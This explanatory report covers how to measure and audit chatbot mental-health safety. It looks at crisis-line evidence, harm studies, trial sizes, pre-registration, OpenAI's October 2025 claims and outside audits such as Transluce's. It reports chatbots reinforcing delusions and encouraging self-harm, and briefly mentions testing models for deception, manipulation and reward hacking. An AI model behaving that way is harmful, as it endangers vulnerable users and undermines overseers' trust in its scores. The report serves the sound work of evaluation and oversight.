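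People who do contact a crisis line may not get an answer. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the national crisis line, 988, has answered a growing share of calls, but its answer rates for texts and chats have fluctuated. This could matter a lot for people who confide in a chatbot, since they may prefer typing to calling.

There is some good evidence that crisis lines save lives. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, reports on a study that compared suicides among Americans aged 15 to 23 with a projection from earlier trends. Between 988's launch in July 2022 and December 2024, there were nearly 4,400 fewer deaths than projected, a difference of 11%. The gap was larger in the ten states where calls had increased most, and England, which had no comparable line, saw no similar change. The researchers could not rule out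 other causes. The study also evaluated an entire national service, so it does not show what effect one more referral from a chatbot would have.

Evidence about individual callers is weaker. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes only two randomized trials, one of which measured later effects. It also covers a study of 654 callers whom a crisis line had referred to health care. About 42% followed through, including 77% of those already in treatment and 26% of the rest. If chatbot referrals work similarly, they will do least for people who have no other support.

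People's impressions of whether a hotline helped them may not match their outcomes. In *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*, people with borderline personality disorder had access to a special hotline for a year. Only 34% used it, but 75% said its availability helped them avoid a suicide attempt or self-injury. Even so, the group with access averaged as many hospital admissions and emergency visits as the control group.

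Suppose an update refers 10,000 more people a week to a crisis line. If 5% of them contact the line, 80% of those get an answer, and one conversation in 50 prevents a suicide attempt, the update prevents eight attempts a week. The replies would get the same grades if nobody contacted the line, although the update would then prevent no attempts this way.

### Users who leave or stop talking

A user who dislikes being referred to a crisis line might switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. The first company would then record one fewer difficult conversation, and perhaps fewer undesired responses, even though the user was getting worse replies elsewhere. DelusionEval found that some recent models still reinforced delusions in most of their replies, so the user could easily find such a chatbot.

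Other users may stay but stop mentioning suicide. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that study participants may hide suicidal thoughts if they know researchers will step in, though the evidence the paper cites is mixed. A chatbot that shows a crisis banner at every mention of death could have the same effect. The company's detector would then find fewer conversations about suicide, and the company might wrongly conclude that users were getting better.

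*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which surveyed people who had turned to AI during a mental-health crisis and interviewed experts, found that the conversations often made people readier to seek human help. A grader who checked only for a referral could miss this benefit. But people who volunteer such accounts may have had better experiences than most. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, notes that a few users credit an AI companion with preventing a suicide attempt, but warns that finding a chatbot helpful does not prove it is safe and that using one may delay professional care.

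### What researchers know about harm to users

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 papers. It lists 22 kinds of harm, all drawn from 32 papers that discuss possible harms without presenting new data. Of these 32, 13 mention privacy and nine mention risks to people who are suicidal or severely ill. Because the counts reflect what researchers worry about, they can't be used to estimate how often each harm occurs.

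Another 29 papers cover chatbots for mental-health support. Of these, 18 tested how chatbots reply to invented messages or cases, and only two studied conversations with patients. Of the seven papers on psychosis, six were conceptual and one tested models. Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between harmful replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". They did not assess the quality of the papers and may have missed some, since their reviewers agreed only moderately on which to include (kappa of 0.44).

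Surveys differ on how often users encounter harmful replies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American teenagers, 14.7% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. A survey in the review by Diel and colleagues suggests that regular users rarely encounter harmful content. The surveys may have covered different chatbots or defined encouragement differently, and neither shows how the replies affected users.

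### Randomized studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 adults. Seven of the researchers were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

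On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month might have turned to ChatGPT more often, so the extra use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

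After adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found that people with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent on it than people who used text. A grader looking for signs of emotional reliance might well have rated the engaging voice as riskier because it was more expressive.

This result may not be robust. The engaging voice led people to chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. In their summary of the experiment, Diel and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The average participant also used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, far less than the heavy users in the lawsuits.

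*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College to provide mental-health treatment. The trial involved 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more in the group given Therabot than in the group on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the number of participants as 106, which is probably the number who received the chatbot immediately.

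The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's replies can affect people's symptoms, though a waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it know they are getting no treatment. The trial does not show that improving a general-purpose chatbot's replies would have a similar effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of the well-being app Flourish at several institutions, found gains in positive emotions and a sense of belonging, but it does not show this either.

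### Cohorts, health records and case reports

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and later resurveyed 439 of them. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The nearly two-thirds who dropped out of the study may have fared differently. It is also uncertain whether using chatbots this way lowers well-being or low well-being leads people to use them. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the other way around.

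Two studies followed users of purpose-built chatbots without a control group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) tracked 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months, and also had clinicians review the chatbot's safeguards. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, 2026) measured changes over the first four weeks among users of Ash, the chatbot whose conversations Slingshot audited. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Still, it would be a good start to survey Ash users who also agree to an audit of their conversations, because researchers could then check whether those who got worse replies also had worse outcomes.

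*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* searched Danish psychiatric records for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed, most often by strengthening delusions. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The 38 patients are about 0.07% of that total, but this percentage is not a rate of harm. Clinicians had to learn about the chatbot use and write it down, so they probably missed many cases. Some of the 38 patients might also have deteriorated without a chatbot.

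It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot has made a user's illness worse. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. After six weeks of medication, he had improved little. The chatbot may have sustained his delusions, his illness may have led him to use it, or both may be true.

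*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm. Of these, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% job loss. In 45%, the person appeared to have developed a new mental illness. The researchers also recorded whether the chatbot had validated delusions. But people submitted these reports because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the study cannot show how many users got similar replies without being harmed.

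News coverage has the same limitation, and repeated stories about the best-known cases can make harm look more common than it is. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 articles described only 36 different people.

| Study | Design | People | What it shows about replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Randomized, four weeks | 981 | Emotional cues in the chats, coded by software |
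| Heinz and colleagues | Randomized, against a waiting list | 210 | Whether one chatbot is better than waiting |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Two surveys | 1,182, then 439 | How people used the chatbot, not how well it replied |
| *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* | Search of health records | 38 cases | What clinicians happened to note |
| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* | Case series | 185 reports | What people said the chatbot had done |

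None of these studies shows whether users who received replies with worse safety grades later came to more harm. Fang and colleagues came closest, because they had chats and outcomes for the same ordinary users, but they detected emotional cues rather than grading replies against a safety standard. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* includes graded replies, but only from the chat logs of people who had reported harm. A proper test would also need graded chat logs from users who did well.

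### How many people a trial would need

Suppose 2% of at-risk users of the old model attempt suicide during a trial, and the new model would lower this to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are now the shares of users who attempt suicide with the old and new models. The answer is about 10,800 per group, or 21,600 in total. The number changes a great deal with the outcome and the size of the effect. All the rates below are invented:

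| Outcome | Old model | New model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with human help | 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| Suicide attempt | 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| Suicide attempt, smaller effect | 2% | 1.75% | about 46,000 |
| A rarer outcome, such as admission to intensive care | 0.2% | 0.15% | about 110,000 |

A 25% fall in attempts is a lot to expect from better replies alone, so the third row may be more realistic than the second. The studies so far are much too small to detect either effect. At a 2% rate, a trial the size of Therabot's would have, on average, about two attempts in each group.

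Even a trial of 21,600 at-risk people would be very large for a university. If only 37% completed the follow-up, as in *Living with AI Companions*, researchers would have to recruit about 58,000. But 21,600 is less than 2% of the people who express suicidal intent to ChatGPT in a week. Even if only one in 20 of them agreed to take part, OpenAI could recruit about 60,000 volunteers from one week's users.

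### Consent, privacy and health records

Diel and colleagues note that randomized trials are often unethical in research on harm. Nobody should assign a suicidal person to a chatbot known to be dangerous, but a randomized rollout compares two models that people would be using anyway. An independent board should watch the results and be able to stop the trial, as happened in the arrhythmia trial.

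When a study asks participants about suicide, contacting those whose answers suggest high risk may save lives, but it may also discourage honest answers. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a panel of 24 experts, nearly all of whom agreed that researchers should contact these participants quickly. In a review of 59 studies, researchers monitored answers and intervened in only 58% of them.

Record linkage avoids many of these questions by using information that hospitals already collect. With participants' consent, the company could send an independent body each person's coded identifier and the model they were using. A health service would send the same identifiers with records of any relevant hospital visits or deaths. Researchers would receive only the combined data, without names or transcripts. To test whether grades predict harm, the company could also send the number of undesired responses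 each person received.

Linking users to their health records is easier in a country such as Denmark, where one regional service holds psychiatric records for tens of thousands of patients, than where records are scattered among many providers. These records omit suicide attempts that never lead to medical care. A rise in hospital visits could also mean that the new model persuaded more people to seek help, so researchers would need to distinguish visits after an attempt from visits to prevent one.

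Chat records that reveal suicidal thoughts could seriously harm users if they leaked to an employer or insurer, and Diel and colleagues point out that US health-privacy rules do not automatically cover chatbots. People who agree to let researchers link their chats to their medical records may therefore be unusually trusting, and some may confide less once they know the two can be connected. Randomly assigning participants to models would keep the comparison between models fair, but the results might not apply to people who are more protective of their privacy.

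### Acting before the outcomes are known

Companies don't need a trial before they stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide. A reply that encourages suicide is wrong even if the user ignores it, just as a doctor who mocked a suicidal patient would be at fault even if the patient recovered. Reducing the number of such replies is therefore an improvement, whatever happens to measured outcomes.

This argument is weaker for criteria that matter mainly because of their effects, such as naming a crisis line, reminding users that the chatbot is not a clinician or ending a conversation. DistressBench's separate scores for harmless and helpful replies roughly follow this distinction. Acting on clinicians' best judgment about these criteria still makes sense, because a trial could take years and people are using chatbots in the meantime. Manyara and colleagues note that medical regulators make a similar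 compromise when they use surrogate outcomes to speed up approval of treatments for serious conditions that have no good treatment.

The guideline asks researchers to state in the abstract that they measured a surrogate, to discuss whether the trial could have detected harm, and to explain how they will check the outcome that matters. A chatbot company could do all three in an announcement. It could also immediately report measures closer to the outcome, such as how many users open a crisis link after seeing it, or how many say in an optional message the next day that they have talked to someone.

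## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting it in full

A company can mislead readers without publishing a false number if it measures an update's effect in several ways and announces only the best result. Suppose an update really cuts undesired responses by 40%, and the company has nine independent estimates of the reduction, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The largest of the nine will be about 55% on average. Even honest people can report results this way, because they easily persuade themselves that the measure with the best result was the right one all along.

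Pre-registration guards against this because the company has to commit to a measure, an older model for comparison, subgroups and dates before it has any results. It can still run other analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which ones it added.

### Evidence from medicine

Outcome switching is a mismatch between the outcomes researchers registered and the ones they published. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, lists its main forms as dropping the main outcome, adding a new one, swapping a main outcome with a secondary one, and changing when the main outcome is measured. Across 27 studies of the problem, the median share of trials with a mismatch in the main outcome was 31%.

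The *COMPare* project checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Its researchers compared each report with the trial's original protocol or registry entry. The reports correctly gave 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. The researchers wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guidelines, under which researchers should declare such changes.

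Registration therefore lets others catch researchers who switch outcomes, but it doesn't stop the switching. The checks took between one and seven hours per trial. A registry also has to keep every version of a plan. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 German trials and found that 55% had changed a main outcome after the trial started and 23% had made a major change. In 14% of the trials, the published outcome matched the latest registry entry only because the researchers had edited the entry.

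*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered before publication, only two did. Twelve of these 25 showed a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without registration many more might have been reported as successes.

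The outcomes measured also changed around 2000. Many of the earlier trials measured surrogates such as artery width or blood pressure, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change doesn't explain the drop, because among trials that counted such events, about half of the earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones. Fewer effective new drugs may have been available by then, which could explain part of the drop.

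Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period suggest a less dramatic effect. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) found that trials without advance registration tended to show benefits about 19% larger, measured by the odds ratio. The 95% interval ran from 35% larger to 2% smaller, so the difference could be due to chance. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) had favorable results, compared with 64% of registered ones. But *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found significant results in nearly equal shares of registered (53%) and unregistered (56%) acupuncture trials. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, though the size of the reduction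 is unknown.

### Room for choice in the October 2025 announcement

OpenAI reported on three areas, used three kinds of evidence and compared the new model with two older ones. That makes 18 possible comparisons. OpenAI published nine, because it used only one of the older models for each kind of evidence.

The announcement leaves other choices open too. The live figures come from undated "recent production traffic". The psychosis figure covers "challenging" conversations, and the measure counts all replies that "do not fully comply" with the taxonomy rather than only serious failures. If each of these three choices had just two reasonable options, there would be 144 possible results instead of 18.

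None of this is evidence that OpenAI picked its results unfairly. It may never have calculated the missing nine. All nine published results favored the new model. That would happen only about once in 500 times if the model were no better and the results were independent, though they are not fully independent, and this assumes that OpenAI didn't leave out bad ones. The company also published the smaller gains that clinicians found, and its headline left out the largest reduction it could have claimed, 94% on automated tests of emotional reliance. The freedom to choose results is therefore more a reason to doubt the exact size of the improvement than to doubt that the model improved.

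OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, so it could explain away a bad result next year by pointing to a new method. A registered plan would make that harder because the company would have to announce the new method before seeing the results.

### Reporting guidelines that fit

Four medical guidelines cover parts of a claim like OpenAI's:

- **CONSORT 2025** is a 30-item checklist for reporting randomized trials, set out by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *CONSORT 2025 statement*.
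- **CONSORT-AI** adds 14 items for trials of AI systems to the previous edition of CONSORT. It comes from Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.
- **TRIPOD-LLM** covers medical studies that develop or test language models, and comes from Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*.
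- **CHART** covers studies that put health questions to chatbots and grade the answers. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*.

OpenAI's announcement was not a medical paper, so it did not have to follow any of them. Comparing it with them still shows what a fuller report would add:

| What the guidelines ask for | Guideline | OpenAI's October 2025 announcement |
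|---|---|---|
| Registration, and where to find the plan | CONSORT 2025 | Mentions neither |
| Main measures fixed in advance, with dates | CONSORT 2025 | Does not say when it chose the measures |
| The exact version tested | CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD-LLM, CHART | Dates both versions of GPT-5, but not GPT-4o |
| Absolute and relative effects, with their precision | CONSORT 2025 | Both models' scores for automated tests, only relative reductions for the rest, no intervals |
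| How the researchers chose the sample size | CONSORT 2025, CHART | Gives some sample sizes, but no reasons |
| Graders' qualifications, instructions and agreement | TRIPOD-LLM | Gives professions and agreement, but not instructions |
| Harms and unintended effects | CONSORT 2025 | No measure of needless refusals |

The rule on absolute and relative effects is probably the easiest to adopt. For an outcome with two possible results, such as a reply that passes or fails, CONSORT 2025 calls for the result in each group, the absolute and relative effect sizes, and a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. A company that has calculated a relative reduction already has the rate for each group, so publishing both rates would take no extra work.

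Some less obvious items also apply well here. Gallifant and colleagues ask for the dates of the newest text in the training data and the test data, which would help readers judge whether the model could have been trained on the test. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to say whether the AI system changed during the trial, and to analyze its errors or explain why they did not. For a chatbot, the error analysis could describe the kinds of conversations in which the new model still fails.

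Other items need adapting. The rules on random assignment apply to live experiments but not to a fixed set of test conversations. CHART includes an item on providing all of the chatbot's replies, which is fine for invented conversations, but publishing replies from real conversations would expose users. For those, the company could instead publish one row per conversation with the model version and the clinicians' grades, but no text.

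The guidelines are weakest on registration. CHART asks for a study protocol but not for proof that the researchers wrote it before they had results, and it has no item on registration. TRIPOD-LLM asks about registration only when researchers test a model in a healthcare setting. A company could therefore test a chatbot on invented conversations, register nothing, and still follow either guideline in full. Huo and colleagues tell researchers who run randomized trials of chatbots to use CONSORT as well, so a live experiment would face a stricter standard.

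A complete report can also describe a bad test. Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT 2025 does not recommend how to design a trial and is not a tool for rating quality. A company could satisfy it while measuring something that matters little to users.

### Registered tests of chatbots

It is unclear whether anyone has registered a test of chatbots' mental-health safety in advance. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* comes from a study listed in the German clinical trial registry, but it examined how patients used a language model rather than whether the replies were safe.

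Tests that only grade replies can follow a good plan and still leave readers unable to confirm it. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five chatbots with 61 questions and found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all of them. The researchers say they set their criteria and statistical methods before scoring the replies. That may well be true, but they say they did not register the plan, so readers cannot check. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* followed CHART and named safety as its main outcome, so readers at least know which result matters most.

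Existing guidelines have had limited influence. In *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, one research team answered the request for a protocol with "N/A". *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models and none published its prompts in full.

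### A model registration

Suppose a company expects an update to halve undesired responses in conversations about suicide. It could register the following plan before the experiment starts. All the numbers are invented:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who let the company use their chats for research. A random 5% get the new version and another 5% keep the old one, for 14 days. |
| Unit of count | Each person's first conversation that opens with a message showing signs of suicidal thoughts. |
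| Comparator | The version in use on the day of registration, identified by its date, with the same hotline features and rerouting rules as the new one. |
| Primary measure | The share of these conversations with at least one undesired response, under a taxonomy published with the plan. The company will report both rates, the absolute and relative reductions, and 95% intervals. |
| Grader | Two clinicians who did not help train the model and do not know which version wrote the replies. A third settles disagreements. |
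| Sample size | 3,000 randomly chosen conversations per version. |
| Stopping rule | No early stop for good results. An independent board reviews serious failures every week and can stop the experiment if the new version looks more dangerous. |
| Harms | Needless refusals in 3,100 harmless conversations per version, such as those about grief or crime fiction. The 95% interval must rule out a rise of more than 1 percentage point. |
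| Subgroups | Language, and conversations of more than 20 messages. The company will label any others as exploratory. |
| Release date | Within 60 days of the last conversation, whatever the result, and no later than any announcement that uses it. |

The unit of count depends on the opening message because the new model cannot have influenced it. This means the main measure misses people who reveal their distress gradually, so the company should add a secondary measure that includes them, such as the number of undesired responses per 100,000 people assigned to each version.

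The sample size depends on what the company wants to claim. If the old version fails in 10% of conversations and the new one in 5%, about 430 conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting some improvement. But the estimate would be too imprecise to support a claim that failures had halved. With 3,000 per version, the 95% interval for the relative reduction would run from about 40% to 59%. In its plan, the company could commit to announcing a fall of "about half" only if the interval includes 50% and excludes any reduction smaller than a third. If the true failure rate had halved, the interval would exclude such small reductions about 85% of the time.

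The company would need more conversations if failures were rarer. With a baseline failure rate of 2%, it would need about 14,000 per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a reduction smaller than a third. The plan could have a statistician check the combined failure rate after the first 1,000 grades, without seeing which version produced each failure, and the company would enlarge the sample if the rate was lower than expected. Nobody could use this adjustment to favor one version, because the combined rate doesn't show which version fails less often.

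The stopping rule matters because a company can check a live experiment whenever it likes. If the company tests for a difference between two equally safe versions ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result, its chance of wrongly finding a difference rises from 5% to about 19%.

Grading would take a lot of work but is feasible. If two clinicians graded each of 6,000 conversations, at five minutes per grade, the work would take about 1,000 hours, or 20 hours each for a team of 50. OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians supported its work on the October update. Privacy may be the larger obstacle, since clinicians would read real conversations about suicide. The company would first need to get clear consent and remove identifying details, which Slingshot's audit shows is possible on a smaller scale.

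### If models change too fast

OpenAI's schedule suggests that companies could finish a registered test before the model is out of date, though they may object that they couldn't. OpenAI launched the October model on 3 October and announced the results 24 days later, which would have left time for a two-week experiment and ten days of grading. Companies could also reuse most of the plan for each release, changing only the version names, dates and expected rates.

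A company that finds a dangerous fault in the middle of an experiment may still need to fix it. It should then record the change and its date in the registry, and report the results from before and after the fix separately. When journal editors complained that *COMPare* expected trials to be perfect from the outset, its researchers replied that changes are allowed but the report has to declare them. They followed this rule themselves when they added two outcomes at the end of their project and declared the addition.

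If every user needs a fix immediately, the company can still register a plan for analyzing the chat logs before anyone grades them. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* notes that some definitions of advance registration include plans that researchers register before they view the data. This is weaker than registering before the conversations take place, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone has already looked at the logs.

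### Sealed plans and frozen test sets

Companies may also object that publishing a test lets developers train on it. A live experiment mostly avoids this problem because its conversations do not exist yet. For an automated test, the company can publish the plan and keep the conversations hidden.

A company can later prove that it did not swap the test conversations if it first publishes a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file from the code. The company posts the hash in a registry that records the date, then runs the old and new models on the same conversations. When it retires the test, it releases the conversations, and anyone can check that they produce the same code.

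The same method can seal the plan itself if its details would reveal an unreleased product or help people get around a safeguard. But a company could seal ten plans and open only the one that gave a favorable result. The registry should show how many plans each company has sealed, and every plan should become public on a date fixed in advance, even if the company has abandoned the update.

A time stamp also cannot show that the company hadn't already run the test in private. For a live experiment, the plan can cover only conversations that happen after the stamp. For an automated test, the company could seal the plan before it finishes training the new model, when no results for that model can exist. The hash would not show whether the company then trained the model on the hidden conversations, which is another reason for an outside body to hold them.

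None of this needs to delay a safety update. A company could release the update without a registered plan and still publish its measurements, as long as it labeled them exploratory.

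## Third-party audits: access and independence

A registered plan stops a company from changing its analysis after it sees the results, but readers still have to trust its counts. To check those, an outside body needs access to data that the public lacks. How much access it needs depends on the claim:

| Check | Access needed | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the public product | An account or the developer interface | That one available version replies better than another | How often real users get bad replies |
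| Re-running the company's own tests | The test conversations, the grader and both model versions | Test scores, such as the rise from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania | Whether the test conversations are typical |
| Recomputing a live-traffic figure | Conversation logs, the detector and the grades | OpenAI's reductions of 65% and 80% | Whether users came to less harm |

A company could truthfully say that auditors confirmed its improvement even if they only re-ran a challenge set. Readers might then assume the auditors had also confirmed the 65% figure. An audit report should therefore state exactly which figure it covers.

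Re-running a test with the company's own grader reproduces any mistakes the grader makes, but it would still reveal some problems, such as a reported score that was the best of several runs.

### Verifying the 65% figure

OpenAI reported a 65% fall in live traffic twice, once for psychosis and mania and once for suicide and self-harm. To verify either figure, an auditor would need to:

1. Obtain the detector that picked out the sensitive conversations, including its threshold, and run the same version on the traffic from before and after the update.
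2. Obtain every dated version of the taxonomy and the grader's instructions, and choose one version for grading both periods.
3. Draw a random sample of flagged conversations from each period, including ones that the company's grader passed.
4. Sample the unflagged conversations as well, to look for cases the detector missed.
5. Have clinicians regrade the samples without knowing the date, the model or the company's grade.
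6. Check a log of product changes for anything else that could explain the fall, such as new rerouting rules or hotline banners.

The auditor could then calculate both failure rates and the reduction. Suppose the old version failed in 10% of flagged conversations and the new one in 3.5%. Regrading 1,000 conversations from each period would give a 95% interval of about 49% to 76% for the reduction, which is good support for a claim of 65%. If the rates were 1% and 0.35%, samples of the same size would give an interval from an 18% increase to a 90% reduction. The auditor would then need about 10,000 conversations from each period for similar precision.

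The unflagged messages are harder to check. In the earlier example of a detector for psychosis, about a million messages went unflagged, and only ten of them were real cases. The auditor could run a much looser detector that flags 10,000 of the million and catches eight of the ten. One in 1,250 of the newly flagged messages would then be a real case, compared with one in 100,000 before, and an LLM judge could narrow the pool further before clinicians read them. The two cases that both detectors miss would remain practically impossible to find.

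The company also has to keep its old logs, so it should arrange the audit before the update. The auditor has to know that the logs are complete. One way to test this is to chat with the product from ordinary accounts beforehand and check that those conversations appear in the logs.

### What Transluce could see

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation is probably the closest thing yet to an outside audit of several companies' mental-health replies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to their apps, and Transluce used anonymized data from OpenAI and Anthropic to help validate its simulations and judges. The evaluation found large improvements in newer models.

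Transluce had more access than most outside researchers get, but not enough to recompute the 65% figure. That would require graded real conversations from before and after the update, and Transluce graded simulated ones.

Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three companies. This is a useful precedent because a contract can affect what an evaluator is free to publish. A template may not show what each company negotiated separately, so publishing the signed agreements would be better.

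### Transluce's funding and AEF-1

In 2025, Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted personal donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers that year, and it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, when it last updated the policy.

Transluce's safeguards address several of the obvious risks to its independence. Funders get no editorial control, and Transluce holds no equity in AI developers. Staff can't evaluate a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. When Transluce publishes results, it discloses any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

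Still, 38% of revenue is a lot to lose, and donors can stop giving without explanation. Many employees of AI companies also own shares whose value depends partly on the company's reputation. The 38% may understate the connection, because the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It would exclude a donation from someone who had left the month before and still held shares.

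There is no sign that this money changed the mental-health results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was among the older models with the highest rates of reinforcing delusions or mania, and anyone can regrade the published transcripts. Publishing the transcripts does less to guard against bias in the choice of tests, because readers can't tell from them which tests Transluce decided not to run.

Transluce disclosed the conditions of its evaluation under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued the standard in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, so it is reporting against a standard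 that its own network wrote.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. For example, one question on its checklist is whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. That question misses people who have just left, used to consult for the company or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held.

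Bak-Coleman cites Transluce's mental-health report as one example. One of its coauthors had previously consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor on the system card for GPT-4o, which the report evaluated. This is weak evidence of bias, since the consulting was on a different subject and GPT-4o performed poorly. The standard's general rule on potential conflicts might also cover such cases. But Bak-Coleman is right that a checklist should include a question about recent work, and adding one would take almost no effort.

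### The embedded pilot at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations would assess its work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's part is a six-week pilot starting in early December. It covers tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), but does not cover mental health.

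The terms still matter here because a mental-health audit might use similar ones. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in detail:

| Subject | Terms of the pilot |
|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
| Payment | None to Transluce or its staff. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. |
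| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. |
| Publication | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Results on internal-only models stay private. |
| Disputes | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted report. |

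Transluce says it will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. This is a valuable safeguard because it lets readers see where the assessment was incomplete.

The access is narrower than outside evaluators had hoped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

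The redaction rule is also looser than the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Transluce's chief executive. The letter would allow only temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

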